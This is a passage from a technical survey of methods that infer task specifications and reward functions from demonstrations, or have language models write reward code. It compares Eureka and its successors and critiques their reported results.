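P(ξ | φ) = P_random(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not.

For N demonstrations, p can be estimated as the share that satisfy φ. The factor P_random(ξ) is the same for every specification and drops out of the comparison. Taking logarithms leaves the support for φ:

N · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The posterior probability of φ is proportional to the exponential of this support if all candidates were equally probable beforehand. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also set this probability to zero whenever p is below q. Without that rule, a specification and its opposite would always receive equal support.

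Suppose nine out of ten demonstrations satisfy a candidate specification. If random actions would satisfy it 20% of the time, the support is 10 × (0.9 ln 4.5 + 0.1 ln 0.125), or about 11.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The demonstrations are then about 95,000 times as probable as under random actions. If random actions would satisfy it 85% of the time, the support is only about 0.1 nats, a factor of 1.1. So people who repeatedly deliver coffee probably intend to, but people who repeatedly miss the one plant in a far corner may never have noticed it, since random actions would usually miss it too.

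The formula favours strict specifications. When every demonstration satisfies φ, the support is −N ln q, which grows without limit as q shrinks. The strictest candidate, "do exactly what one of these demonstrators did", would score highest whenever it was included, so the result depends heavily on which candidates a person allows.

Comparing candidates by strictness also reduces how often the search has to compute q. Checking demonstrations against a formula is easy, but computing q is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. If two candidates accept the same demonstrations and one implies the other, the stricter one has the lower q and therefore at least as much support. The algorithm orders the candidates by implication, starts from the strictest, and computes q only for those that accept more demonstrations than their stricter neighbours.

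In the experiment, a robot already had the rule "recharge and avoid lava". Five demonstrations were meant to teach it that after stepping in water it must visit a drying tile before recharging. The candidates were 930 formulas about four tile colours, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The algorithm computed q for 172 of them and returned exactly the missing rule in about 95 seconds. This rule was then joined to the old one with "and". This is a single test on a small grid, and the researchers had designed a set of candidates that contained the answer.

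### Allowing for bad luck

The maximum-entropy formula uses only one fact about each demonstration, whether it succeeded. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) describes an agent that heads for a yellow tile, steers around red ones, and fails because the wind pushes it off course. A human observer would still guess the task. With p fixed at 0.9, however, the formula multiplies the probability of a failed attempt by 0.1/(1 − q), which is smallest for the strictest candidate. The true task came out less probable than either of its two parts or no task at all.

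The formula goes wrong because it lets the demonstrator's predicted actions depend on the future, as if the agent knew when the wind would blow. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replace it with maximum causal entropy, under which an action may depend only on the history h so far:

Q(h, a) = the average of V over the possible next states

V(h) = ln Σₐ exp Q(h, a)

π(a | h) = exp(Q(h, a) − V(h))

At the end of an episode, V is θ if the trajectory satisfies φ and 0 if it does not. A larger θ describes a more competent demonstrator, and the algorithm adjusts θ until the policy succeeds as often as the demonstrations do. If θ = 3, a last move that succeeds with probability 31/32 has a value of about 2.9 and one that always fails has a value of 0, so the model chooses the first about 18 times as often as the second. In the windy example, the causal version made the true task more than three times as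 likely as the alternatives.

The values now depend on entire histories. With four moves and a wind that either blows or does not, each step has eight branches, so ten steps produce about a billion histories. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compress the tree of histories into a binary decision diagram, a graph that evaluates a yes-or-no function by testing one bit at a time. Two bits encode each move, and five coin flips encode a gust with probability 1/32.

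The algorithm shrinks the tree by merging identical subtrees and removing any test whose two answers lead to the same place. For example, once the robot has touched lava, every continuation fails, so the rest of that branch collapses into a single 0. Two histories that leave the robot on the same tile, at the same time and equally wet can share one subtree. The formula for V adds ln 2 whenever two options are equally good, so the algorithm still adds ln 2 for every action bit it skips.

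The diagram grows at most linearly with episode length. It also grows with the number of states in an automaton that can monitor the specification, and in the worst case that automaton needs a separate state for every history. The computation is therefore polynomial only for tasks that need little memory, a condition the case for automata also depends on.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the method on an 8 by 8 grid where the agent had ten steps to recharge, had to avoid lava, and had to dry off before recharging if it got wet. One of the six demonstrations failed because the agent kept slipping, and it was not labeled as a failure. The diagram for the full task had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build. The scores below are log-likelihoods relative to random actions.

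| Specification | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Eventually recharge | 5 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three rules | 27 |

The true task scored clearly higher than the alternatives despite the failure. The table also shows that a rule's effect on the score depends on which other rules are present. Adding "avoid lava" to "eventually recharge" lowers the score by 1, but adding it to the other two rules together raises the score by 12. A search that builds up a specification one rule at a time could therefore discard a correct rule by trying it too early.

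Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored only a small collection of specifications and left open how to find promising ones. They also considered good prior probabilities essential for avoiding overfitting.

### Letting surprise guide the search

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents DISS, a method for choosing which candidate specifications to try. DISS searches among the infinitely many finite automata that accept or reject sequences of tile colours.

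In one example, an agent slips into water, goes to a drying tile and then continues towards a charger. If the task were only "recharge and avoid lava", the detour would be surprising, because a direct route was available. The detour would make sense if taking the direct route counted as a failure. DISS applies this reasoning repeatedly in a loop.

1. An automaton learner proposes a small automaton that agrees with all the labelled examples so far. At the start there are none.
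2. A planner computes the maximum-causal-entropy policy for that automaton and the surprise of the demonstrations, which is minus the logarithm of their probability.
3. DISS looks for points where an agent could have left the demonstrated path, and calculates how the surprise would change if the paths branching off there became more or less valuable.
4. It picks one of these paths and reverses its label, from success to failure or the other way around. The path joins the examples, and the loop starts again.

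The reversals follow two rules of thumb. If the demonstrator passed up an alternative, it was probably worth less than the current automaton implies. If the demonstrator took a risk, the outcomes that did not happen were probably less bad than the automaton implies.

The L* algorithm asks a teacher for such labels, whereas DISS guesses them and can discard them later. DISS scores each automaton by adding its length in a fixed code to the surprise, so a larger automaton must reduce the surprise enough to offset its extra length. DISS sometimes accepts a worse automaton to avoid getting stuck, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the best so far.

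Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on two problems. In the easier one, they gave it one unfinished demonstration and the requirements that the agent recharge and avoid lava. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the harder one, they gave it two complete demonstrations but neither requirement. The biggest improvement came at round 15, when DISS inferred that touching lava rules out success. DISS did better per round than listing automata from the smallest upwards, and better than choosing the branching points at random. Its advantage in computing time over the listing method was larger in the easier test (353 seconds against 820) than in the harder one (542 against 617).

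The learned automata included the rule about drying off but differed from the true automaton on some other sequences. The map and the 15-step planning limit made many of these alternatives indistinguishable. Only prior assumptions or other information can separate them, as with the building without plants. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of demonstrations.

### Short formulas and formula templates

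One such assumption is that shorter formulas are better. Kasenberg and Scheutz's genetic search scores each formula on brevity and explanatory power, without fixing the relative weight of the two. It returns the formulas that no other formula beats on both scores, and the designer chooses among them.

Explanatory power depends on the violation cost, the smallest number of steps one would have to delete from a trajectory to make the formula true. Later steps count for less. For the formula "never on a plant", a walk that crosses one plant has a violation cost of at most 1, and a walk across ten plants has a higher one. The score subtracts the violation cost of random behaviour, so a formula that is always true has no explanatory power.

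Kasenberg and Scheutz ran the search 20 times in each of two small environments. In one, SlimChance, the agent's goal is always to be in a good state, but its only useful action, *try*, succeeds 1% of the time. The three demonstrations contain 30 attempts and one success. When the score used only the states the agent reached, "always good" did no better than a formula that is always false, and the search returned "always good" in two runs. When the score used the agent's actions, the search returned it in all 20 runs. Like the causal-entropy model, the action-based score gives credit for attempts even when they fail.

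The second environment has a vacuum robot with a battery and a target formula that means, roughly, "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". No run recovered this formula. Every run returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean". The latter scored better than the target on both criteria, since it has three symbols instead of five and explains the demonstrations slightly better. Kasenberg and Scheutz reply that the shorter formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, since they lead to the same trajectories. This is a fair defence for this environment, but it leaves open whether preferring simpler formulas would recover the true objective in others.

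The action-based search took about nine hours per run with 77 states and five actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could have handled both environments and would probably have been faster.

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) makes the search manageable by restricting formulas to one template. Every candidate formula joins three kinds of clause with "and": conditions that must always hold, subtasks the agent must eventually complete, and pairs of subtasks it must complete in a certain order. With five threats to avoid and four places to visit in a single sequence, there are 2⁵ × 2⁴ × 4! = 12,288 candidates, few enough for a computer to list.

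The template excludes some tasks, such as the coffee errand. Its ordering clause for that errand would be ¬office U coffee, which forbids the robot from entering the office before it gets coffee. The errand allows an earlier visit, as long as the robot later returns with the coffee.

Shah and colleagues give every possible condition and subtask a prior probability of 0.8 and compare three priors over the orderings, which allow a single chain of subtasks, several independent chains, or branching trees. To score a candidate formula against the demonstrations, they assume that a random demonstration would satisfy each clause independently with probability 1/2. A demonstration that satisfies a formula with n clauses then supports it by a factor of 2ⁿ. This is the maximum-entropy factor p/q with p = 1 and q = 2⁻ⁿ. Because q depends only on the number of clauses, their method needs no model of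 the environment.

The shortcut gives too much weight to clauses that are easy to satisfy by chance. A clause that random actions would satisfy 85% of the time gains almost no support under the maximum-entropy formula, but under Shah and colleagues' rule it doubles the support with every successful demonstration. As expected, the method picked up clauses that were true of the demonstrations but irrelevant to the task.

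In one experiment, six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With the prior that allows independent chains, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the best formula also required the fork to go down before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this, but it happened in 67 of the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues had set the penalty so that one exception cancels four agreements, so the four exceptions were too few to remove the requirement.

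A harder experiment used 24 simulated air-combat exercises. A mission commander judged whether each exercise had met three objectives, and the method learned from both failures and successes. An earlier version from 2018 learned only from acceptable demonstrations. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. With the prior that allows independent chains, their method scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on the three objectives, while recurrent neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48. The networks were a weak baseline because they had learned to always predict the most common outcome.

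For the objective "lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft", the learned formula contained the correct condition, but it also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. Neither is necessary, but both usually accompanied success. A commander who reads the formula can delete the extra clauses if they look wrong.

### Learning a constraint on a known reward

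Templates require someone who can guess the form of the formula. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) does not use templates, but it assumes that the task reward is known and only a constraint must be learned. It also learns the numerical thresholds in its formulas, such as the 0.2 in "the distance to the red region is greater than 0.2".

ILCL alternates between a genetic search and reinforcement learning. The search looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the policies trained so far violate as often as possible, with a penalty for long formulas. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to maximize reward under that formula. If the new policy still differs from the demonstrations, the next search also favors formulas that its trajectories violate.

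ILCL compares the demonstrations with agents that pursue the reward, rather than with random actions. A rule that random actions satisfy 85% of the time can therefore score highly if breaking it is the quickest way to earn reward. However, ILCL gives a score of zero to any formula that even one demonstration violates. It would therefore reject the candidate that nine of ten demonstrations satisfy, even though that candidate had 11.5 nats of support in the maximum-entropy calculation.

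Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on two navigation tasks, a wiping task and a task in which a gripper inserts a peg into a shallow hole. They used 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the other two. In new environments, five baseline methods broke the true constraint in more than 85.9% of trajectories, except for one baseline on the wiping task. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. Its rate was still 63.3% on the peg task, where the demonstrations used holes tilted by at most 10 degrees and the tests used tilts of 45 and 90 degrees. Most of those violations were small.

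Much of the trouble seems to come from policy training, which weighs constraint violations against reward. Cho and colleagues also took one learned formula per task and examined only the trajectories that obeyed it completely. Between 0 and 18.5% of these broke the true constraint, and the figure for the peg task was 11.2%. A real robot arm using a learned constraint inserted pegs into holes tilted at 90, 60 and −25 degrees.

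The 18.5% figure comes from a navigation task in which the agent had to visit a red, a green and a blue region in that order. The true formula nests three "eventually" operators. The learned one has the form (F blue U green) U red, with distance thresholds close to the true ones. For most starting points it enforces roughly the same order, though this is hard to see at a glance. If the agent starts in the red region, the formula is already true, so the agent doesn't have to visit the other two.

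## The case for free-form code: language models that write and revise rewards

Every method in the last two sections searches a class of candidates that a person has chosen, such as small automata or formulas that fit a template. Yecheng Jason Ma, Linxi Fan, Anima Anandkumar and others instead let a language model write the reward as ordinary code, without choosing such a class first. The model gives every program some probability, and because it has learned from a great deal of code and text, it gives more to programs that resemble what a person would write for the task. It therefore acts as a prior over all reward programs, much as a preference for brevity acts as a prior over formulas.

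A good prior saves a lot of searching. The coffee errand has billions of possible transition tables, but most of the systems below test around 80 programs per search, which can only work if many of those programs start out close to something useful. The systems need the simulator's code and a written description of the task, but no demonstrations. Most also need a way to score finished policies.

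### From templates to free code

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) leaves the language model few choices. According to *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), one language model fills in a template that describes the robot's motion in words, and a second turns that description into code that calls ready-made reward functions and sets their parameters. The language model therefore chooses the reward functions and their parameter values, but a person has already written the formula inside each function. The resulting reward goes to a model-predictive controller, which plans the robot's movements by looking ahead in a simulator (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*).

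*Text2Reward* (2023) removes the ready-made functions. The language model receives a goal, such as "push the chair to the marked position", and a compact, Python-style description of the environment. It then writes a dense reward, which gives the agent feedback throughout the task and not only at the end. According to Jena and colleagues, these rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks, and people could improve them by commenting on the results. In *R2E* (2026), Chang, Liu and colleagues object that both early systems still relied heavily on task-specific templates, worked examples in the prompt and human feedback.

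### How Eureka searches

Ma and colleagues designed Eureka to work without any of these. They start from the reward design problem, which Singh and colleagues defined in 2010. It has four parts:

- a world model M, which is a Markov decision process without its reward
- a space of possible reward functions
- a learning algorithm A, which turns a reward R into a trained policy A(R)
- a fitness function F, which gives each policy a score

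The aim is to find the reward R that makes F(A(R)) as high as possible. In Eureka, R is a piece of code.

F is often a poor reward to train on directly. On the two-handed tasks below, for example, it is 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Eureka searches for a reward that leads the agent to a high F. F already defines success, so Eureka doesn't work out what the task is, and if F is wrong, the search has the wrong target. Eureka also isn't limited to potential-based shaping, so a term it adds may change which policy is optimal. The search relies on F to filter out such terms.

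The prompt contains the task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and action variables, without any existing reward. A script extracts these parts, which keeps the prompt short and hides the simulator's inner workings. The language model then writes 16 reward functions independently. Some may crash, but if each had only a 30% chance of running, all 16 would fail in about one round in 300. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

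Eureka trains a policy with each working candidate reward and measures the policy's fitness. It puts the best candidate of the round back into the prompt, and the language model writes 16 new versions of it. After five rounds, or 80 candidates, Eureka returns the best reward from any round. For each environment, Ma and colleagues ran this search five times, generating 400 candidates in total.

The prompt also includes a summary called a reward reflection. Each reward function has to return its components separately as well as their total. Eureka records the value of every component and the fitness at several checkpoints during training, and lists these numbers in the next prompt. A fitness of 0.2 shows only that a reward works badly. If the list also shows that one component stayed near zero throughout training, the language model has a specific line of code to change.

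### Constants, formulas and components

Ma and colleagues illustrate the possible edits with a reward for a robotic hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. In the table, e is the orientation error (0 when the object is aligned), and d is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip.

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | rotation = exp(−20e) | rotation = exp(−30e) |
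| The formula of a component | distance = d | distance = exp(−10d), kept between 0 and 1 |
| The list of components | rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × speed penalty |

Raising 20 to 30 makes the reward stricter, so at an error of 0.05 the rotation component falls from 0.37 to 0.22. A method that only tunes numbers could have made this change, but it could not have replaced d with exp(−10d) or added a penalty on the object's spin speed, because both edits alter the form of the reward.

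The new distance formula corrects a mistake in the earlier version, which, as printed, adds the distance itself to the reward, so the hand gets more reward for moving its fingers away from the object. The new speed penalty seems to contain another mistake. It is zero up to a speed v of 0.5 and exp(−5(v − 0.5)) above that, so past 0.5 it shrinks as the object spins faster. After weighting, the penalty per step is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. Ma and colleagues present this code as an example of successful editing and don't mention the problem.

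### What Eureka achieved in 2023

The evaluation covered 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the simulator, IsaacGym, and 20 came from a benchmark in which two robotic hands work together, for example to hand over an object. The language model was a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's reward functions with those written by the benchmarks' designers. They trained all policies with the same implementation of PPO, whose settings were chosen to suit the human-written rewards. However, Eureka could use the fitness function to choose among hundreds of candidates, probably many more than the human designers tried.

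The paper reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed the expert ones on 83% of the tasks, with a mean normalised improvement of 52%. It also reports that Eureka matched or exceeded human level on all nine IsaacGym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the headline figure seems to count ties as wins.

Eureka did much better than Language to Rewards on the tasks with complicated robots, and about equally well on simple ones such as balancing a pole. This was true even after Eureka's first round, when each method had written 16 rewards. Ma and colleagues had also built the ready-made functions for Language to Rewards from parts of the human-written rewards where they could, which gave the older method an advantage. These results are good evidence that free-form code worked better than a fixed set of parts on these tasks.

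Other experiments tested the parts of Eureka separately. Two rounds of 16 candidates gave better rewards than 32 first attempts, so revising helped more than sampling more first attempts. Without the reward reflection, the average normalised score on the IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the results were worse but still at or above human level on most of these tasks.

Eureka also helped train a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen for many turns in a row. Training had two stages, both using the same reward. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then to move it through the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. Policies trained only on the first stage, or on spinning from scratch, could not complete a single turn.

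Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human rewards, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively but still performed much better than the human rewards. Ma and colleagues see this as a sign that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design. That may be true in some cases, but a low correlation is weak evidence for it, because shaping can change a reward's values a great deal without changing the best policy.

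Ma and colleagues started Eureka from a human-written reward on several of the two-handed tasks, and the result was better than both that reward and the one Eureka wrote on its own. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them.

A person can also replace the fitness function. In one experiment, someone watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and wrote comments on what to improve, which the language model used to revise the reward. Twenty people unfamiliar with the project then compared videos of this runner with videos of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the runner trained with the comments, although it was slightly slower. Its gait was steadier and looked safer, which a speed score would not have measured.

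These results are three years old. More recent studies rerun Eureka with newer language models, and on average it scores below later methods. Jena and colleagues also describe two extensions of Eureka. DrEureka generates both the reward and the range of physical conditions to simulate, and its policies have controlled real walking robots without further training. Eurekaverse has the language model write increasingly difficult training environments.

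### What the successors change

Eureka rewrites a whole program at a time, constants included, so a good formula with a badly chosen weight may score poorly and be discarded. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) has the language model write the formula, then adjusts the parameters separately. During training, it compares the reward's ranking of the robot's attempts with another ranking of the same attempts, and changes the parameters to reduce the disagreement. This improved final performance, including for rewards written by Text2Reward.

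R* (Li and colleagues, 2025) also separates structure from parameters. According to a brief description in *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), R* represents each program as a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the code nest, and creates new programs by swapping branches between two trees. It then tunes the parameters using preferences.

*REvolve* (2024) changes how the search evaluates candidates by having people judge the resulting behaviour. It keeps a population of reward functions and recombines them. Chang and colleagues say that it scores trajectories with an Elo system, the kind used to rate chess players from their wins and losses. Human comparison suits tasks such as driving well, where a person can tell which of two attempts is better but could not easily write a fitness function. The disadvantage is that people have to keep watching and judging.

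*RF-Agent* (2026) organizes its search as a tree in which each node is a reward function and its children are revisions of it. Monte Carlo tree search selects a promising node, prompts the language model to revise it, trains a policy with the revised reward, and passes the result back up the tree to guide later choices. Unlike Eureka, RF-Agent can return to an older reward when a line of revisions stops improving.

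Chang and colleagues' method, R²E, addresses the same weakness by keeping the five best rewards found so far. It also gives the language model three roles. The Explorer proposes unusual rewards, the Guardian makes cautious repairs, and the Evolver combines two good rewards. The second round uses 12 Explorers, two Guardians and two Evolvers, while the last uses no Explorers. On a task with a robotic hand, the Explorer's rewards scored only 4.9 on average, against 18.8 for the Guardian's, but they varied the most.

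MLREF, the method of Liu and colleagues, evolves reusable parts instead of whole programs. The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, but a language model writes the features, which are called modules. Each module has a name, a description and its own code. In every round, the language model can add, delete, modify or completely rewrite modules. MLREF discards new versions that fall too far below the best result so far, and if none is good enough, it goes back to the previous collection of modules.

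MLREF weights each module by combining the language model's assessment with a measure of how closely the module's reward has followed the agent's performance during training, allowing for a delay. Modules that follow performance closely get more weight. The obvious weakness of this measure is that a module's reward can rise with performance without the module having caused any of the improvement. MLREF also adds a bonus for rarely used modules, which keeps the search from settling too early.

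All these methods still train policies repeatedly, which *RF-Agent* names as its main limitation. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, reduce this training for robots that move through crowds. They begin with a simplified human-written reward and eight variants of it. EvoNav first tests candidate rewards without training any policies, by checking whether each one ranks 1,000 recorded trajectories in the same order as a few simple rules, which put success first, then progress, and collisions last. It then trains small policies for 8,000 steps each. Only the final three rounds use full training, with 10 million steps per policy. That makes 24 full training runs, compared with up to 80 in one of Eureka's original searches.

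This saves computation only if the early tests pick out the right candidates. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues show in their main text that scores are distributed similarly at all three stages, but two stages could have identical distributions and still rank the candidates in opposite orders. The results of stopping early are more convincing. After the ranking stage alone, the robot reached its goal in 90.1% of episodes, about the same as the 89.4% for CrowdNav++, an existing method with a hand-designed reward. Success rose to 92.9% after the small-policy stage, and full training added only 0.3 points.

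### Which comparisons are like for like

Scores can be usefully compared only within a single paper. On the task of making a four-legged robot run, reruns of Eureka scored 6.6 in Chang and colleagues' paper and 12.4 in Liu and colleagues'. The language models differed, and the training set-ups probably did too.

Chang and colleagues provide one of the fairest comparisons. They gave Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R²E the same language model, Qwen3-Max, and a budget of 80 candidates each. They report an average over six IsaacGym tasks, on a scale where 0 is the score from training on a sparse success signal and 1 is the score from training on the human-written reward. The last column gives the average without FrankaCabinet, a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

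| Method | Average over six tasks | Average without FrankaCabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve, automatic version | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

(The paper prints 1.85 for REvolve, but the individual task scores give 1.97.)

The order is the same in both columns, but most of the apparent gain over human rewards comes from one task. The human-written reward scored 0.123 on FrankaCabinet, so R²E's perfect score of 1 counts as 8.1 times human level. On the other five tasks together, R²E is 36% above the human rewards and Eureka is 13% above. On one of them, turning an object with a robotic hand, Eureka scored 4.9 and the human reward 6.9, though both scores varied considerably between training runs. The original Eureka paper had reported that Eureka matched or exceeded human level on every IsaacGym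 task.

The comparison is unfair to REvolve in one respect, because Chang and colleagues replaced its human judges with automatic feedback so that all the methods would run without people. Their result is therefore evidence about REvolve's way of recombining rewards, but not about the value of human judgement.

Liu and colleagues also gave the methods nearly equal budgets. MLREF trained 81 candidates in three separate searches and kept the best result, while Eureka and RF-Agent had 80 candidates each. On seven tasks that Liu and colleagues classify as locomotion, MLREF's average normalised score was 3.29, 25.2% above RF-Agent's. On ten manipulation tasks, its average success rate was 0.708, 6.6% above Eureka's.

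Eureka had the highest score on eight of the 17 individual tasks, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. MLREF's averages are higher because it won some tasks by a wide margin, such as FrankaCabinet (0.997 against 0.701 for RF-Agent) and lifting an object with two hands (0.93 against 0.57 for Eureka). Someone who wants a method that rarely fails badly might therefore choose MLREF, but the results do not show that it writes better rewards for most tasks.

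Replacing the language model lowered MLREF's performance more than removing any part of the search. With GPT-4o instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its average on three test tasks fell to 41% of its full result, compared with 73% without the collection of modules and 53% without the language model's written analysis of each round. On the task of removing a bottle cap, the success rate fell from 99% to 4% with GPT-4o. This supports the view that much of the method's performance comes from the language model's prior. An improvement over the 2023 results may therefore come mostly from a better model, unless the older method has been rerun with that model too.

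In Zhao and colleagues' crowd experiments, Eureka, EvoNav and CARD (a method that filters out weak candidates before training) all used the same policy architecture and training procedure. With people who changed their goals along the way, the robot reached its destination in 93.2% of episodes with EvoNav's reward, 91.4% with CARD's, 89.4% with the hand-designed reward and 86.7% with Eureka's. EvoNav also had the fewest collisions, at 4.5% against 7.9% for the hand-designed reward, but its robot entered people's predicted paths more often, with an intrusion ratio of 7.7 against 4.2. The ranking rules in the first stage covered success, progress and collisions, but not intrusions.

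### Rewards at two levels of a task

In practice, free-form rewards are more limited than the language they are written in. Ma and colleagues treat a reward as a function of the environment's current state and action variables, and EvoNav's functions receive only the current state. Neither kind of function has a place to store `has_coffee`, so neither can express the coffee errand unless the simulator already tracks the coffee.

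Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, add a limited form of memory. Their method, L2HR, is for agents that choose a subtask, such as "pick up an egg", and then carry it out with a series of smaller actions. The language model writes two reward functions:

- a high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o), which depends on the previous subtask o⁻, the state s and the next subtask o
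- a low-level reward r_L(s, o, a), which depends on the state, the current subtask and the action a

The high-level reward can express "alternate between apples and eggs" because it can compare o with o⁻. The low-level reward can express "keep away from the stool while fetching an egg" because it takes the agent's current subtask as input. A single reward r(s, a) can express neither if the state omits this information. L2HR adds the two rewards to existing ones for finishing each subtask and the whole task, so the language model only has to describe how the agent should behave along the way.

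The language model writes eight candidate rewards for each level, with no fitness function to guide it and no rounds of revision. L2HR rejects code that contains syntax errors or refers to variables that don't exist, trains policies with the rest, and keeps the policies that still complete the task. Qian and colleagues compared this with a version in which the same model, GPT-4o, wrote a single reward. The table shows what share of the policies that completed the task also followed the high-level instruction perfectly.

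| Environment | Instruction | Single reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| iTHOR | Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 87.5% |
| Kitchen | Chop the ingredients in a given order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

In the first two environments, the single reward could have succeeded only by luck. It had no access to the previous subtask, and the prompt ruled out global variables, so the code could not store it either. The language model often made up variables for the missing information. The kitchen is a better test because a single reward can express the instruction. The code has to work out from coordinates which ingredient the agent is chopping, and only one candidate did this.

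Thirty people also rated videos of the agents from 1 to 5, 15 for each of two environments. The two-level agents scored 4.5 for chopping in the right order, compared with 1.7 for the others. For delivering one type of supply at a time, the scores were 4.8 and 2.4. Qian and colleagues did not compare L2HR with Eureka, so these results do not show how much repeated revision would have helped the single reward. L2HR also depends on a list of subtasks that a person writes in advance, just as a reward machine depends on its propositions.

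## Reward programs recovered from demonstrations

The systems in the last section start from a written description of the task, and Eureka also needs a fitness function that already defines success. Weichao Zhou, Wenchao Li, Silvia Sapora and others start from recorded behaviour and look for a reward program that explains it. Such a program is a guess at the demonstrator's goal and may be wrong even if it fits every demonstration, so the way a method tests its candidates matters a lot.

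### A program with holes

In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021), a person writes a sketch, which is a reward program with some values left blank, and an algorithm fills these holes from demonstrations. In the simplest task, an agent on an 8 by 8 grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal tile. The sketch for this task has five holes, numbered ?₁ to ?₅ in the table.

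| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal | ?₁ |
| Unlock the door | ?₂ |
| Close the door | ?₃, or 0 if the penalties for closing would add up to more than ?₂ |
| Pick up the key | ?₄ before the agent has unlocked the door, 0 afterwards |
| Drop the key | ?₅ before the agent has unlocked the door, 0 afterwards |

The program reads the whole trajectory so far, so it can check whether the agent has already unlocked the door.

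Some ways of filling the holes produce a useless reward. Suppose the agent gets 1 for picking up the key and −0.5 for dropping it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that picks it up and drops it forever collects about 25, more than it would get from reaching a goal with a reward of 10. Zhou and Li therefore let the designer add constraints. The constraint ?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0 rules out this loop, and others give the largest reward to reaching the goal and the second largest to unlocking the door.

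One constraint seems to have the wrong sign. Zhou and Li say it limits the penalty for closing the door, but the printed version, ?₂ + ?₃ ≤ 0, makes the penalty at least as large as the reward for unlocking. If ?₂ is 4 and ?₃ is −5, the cap in the sketch cancels the penalty the first time the agent closes the door, so the penalty never applies.

Because ?₂ and ?₃ also appear inside a condition, the total reward is not a simple weighted sum, and the algorithm cannot rely on gradients through the program. It learns a Gaussian distribution over the values that fill the holes, with one dimension per hole. The training method adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a neural network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, while the agent learns to make the two harder to tell apart. Each round has four steps.

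1. The agent acts, and trains on the reward given by the most likely filling.
2. The algorithm samples several other fillings from the distribution.
3. A neural reward f learns to tell the agent's steps from the demonstrator's. For a filled program l, the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator is exp(f)/(exp(f) + exp(l)).
4. The distribution moves towards fillings that would make this estimate wrong more often. An extra term penalises a most likely filling that breaks a constraint.

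To evaluate a filling, the algorithm needs trajectories suited to it. It assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, as in the maximum-entropy methods for specifications, so it can reweight the current agent's trajectories instead of training a new agent for every sample.

Zhou and Li tested the method on three kinds of grid puzzle with ten demonstrations each. On the door task, agents learned faster than with the default reward, which is given only for reaching the goal, while agents trained with GAIL got almost no reward. One demonstration worked as well as ten on the door task and on a puzzle where the agent searches several rooms for a key. In the hardest puzzle, where most rooms are locked and the keys are in boxes, performance dropped sharply with fewer than six demonstrations. The learned programs also sped up training on larger grids.

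One demonstration can be enough because the person has already supplied most of the reward. In the small door grid, when Zhou and Li removed the constraints, their agents learned only about as fast as with the default reward. The learned numbers matter too. In a larger version of the key-search puzzle, they made learning faster than the default reward did, while random numbers that satisfied the constraints made it slower. However, the sketch for the hardest puzzle is about 40 lines long and reassigns earlier rewards whenever the agent unlocks a door. Zhou and Li say their next goal is to reduce the work of writing sketches.

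### Searching for the whole program

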